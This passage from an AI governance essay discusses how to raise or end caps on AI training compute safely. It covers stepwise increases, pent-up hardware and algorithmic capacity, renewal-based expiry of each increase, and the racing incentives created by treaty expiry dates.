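A reporting trigger can end with little disruption, because companies stop filing reports. Ending a ceiling is more dangerous if developers have built up a lot of capacity to exceed it while it was in force.

Suppose governments have capped training runs at 10^24 FLOP for several years, and companies now own enough chips for a run of 5×10^27. If governments removed the cap all at once, the next model could use 5,000 times as much compute as any earlier legal one, and researchers would have no experience with anything in between. If they instead raised the cap fivefold at a time, they would need six steps to reach 5×10^27. With six months of testing after each step, the process would take three years.

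Unused methods can accumulate under a cap, just as chips can. If researchers have found techniques that are ten times more efficient but barred from use, and governments permit them along with the first fivefold increase in compute, effective compute jumps fiftyfold. It would be safer to change one thing at a time, first allowing larger runs with approved methods and then allowing new methods at the same run size. Plan A similarly raises its limits gradually on both sides, although its long pause would leave far more hardware waiting to be used.

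Somebody must also be able to stop raising the cap partway through the planned increases. Each increase will make the companies richer and their customers more dependent on the new models, so a government that discovers a problem at the fourth increase will face more resistance than it would have at the first. It would help if every increase expired unless officials renewed it after seeing the test results, because the companies would then have to argue for keeping the higher limit.

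An expiry date on the whole cap lets it lapse unless its supporters win another vote. That may be a reasonable concession to get reluctant countries to sign. But in a treaty between rivals, each side knows the date and can prepare for it. A government that expects its rival to start a huge training run as soon as the cap expires will want its own chips installed and its own code ready by then, and might start its own run before the expiry date.
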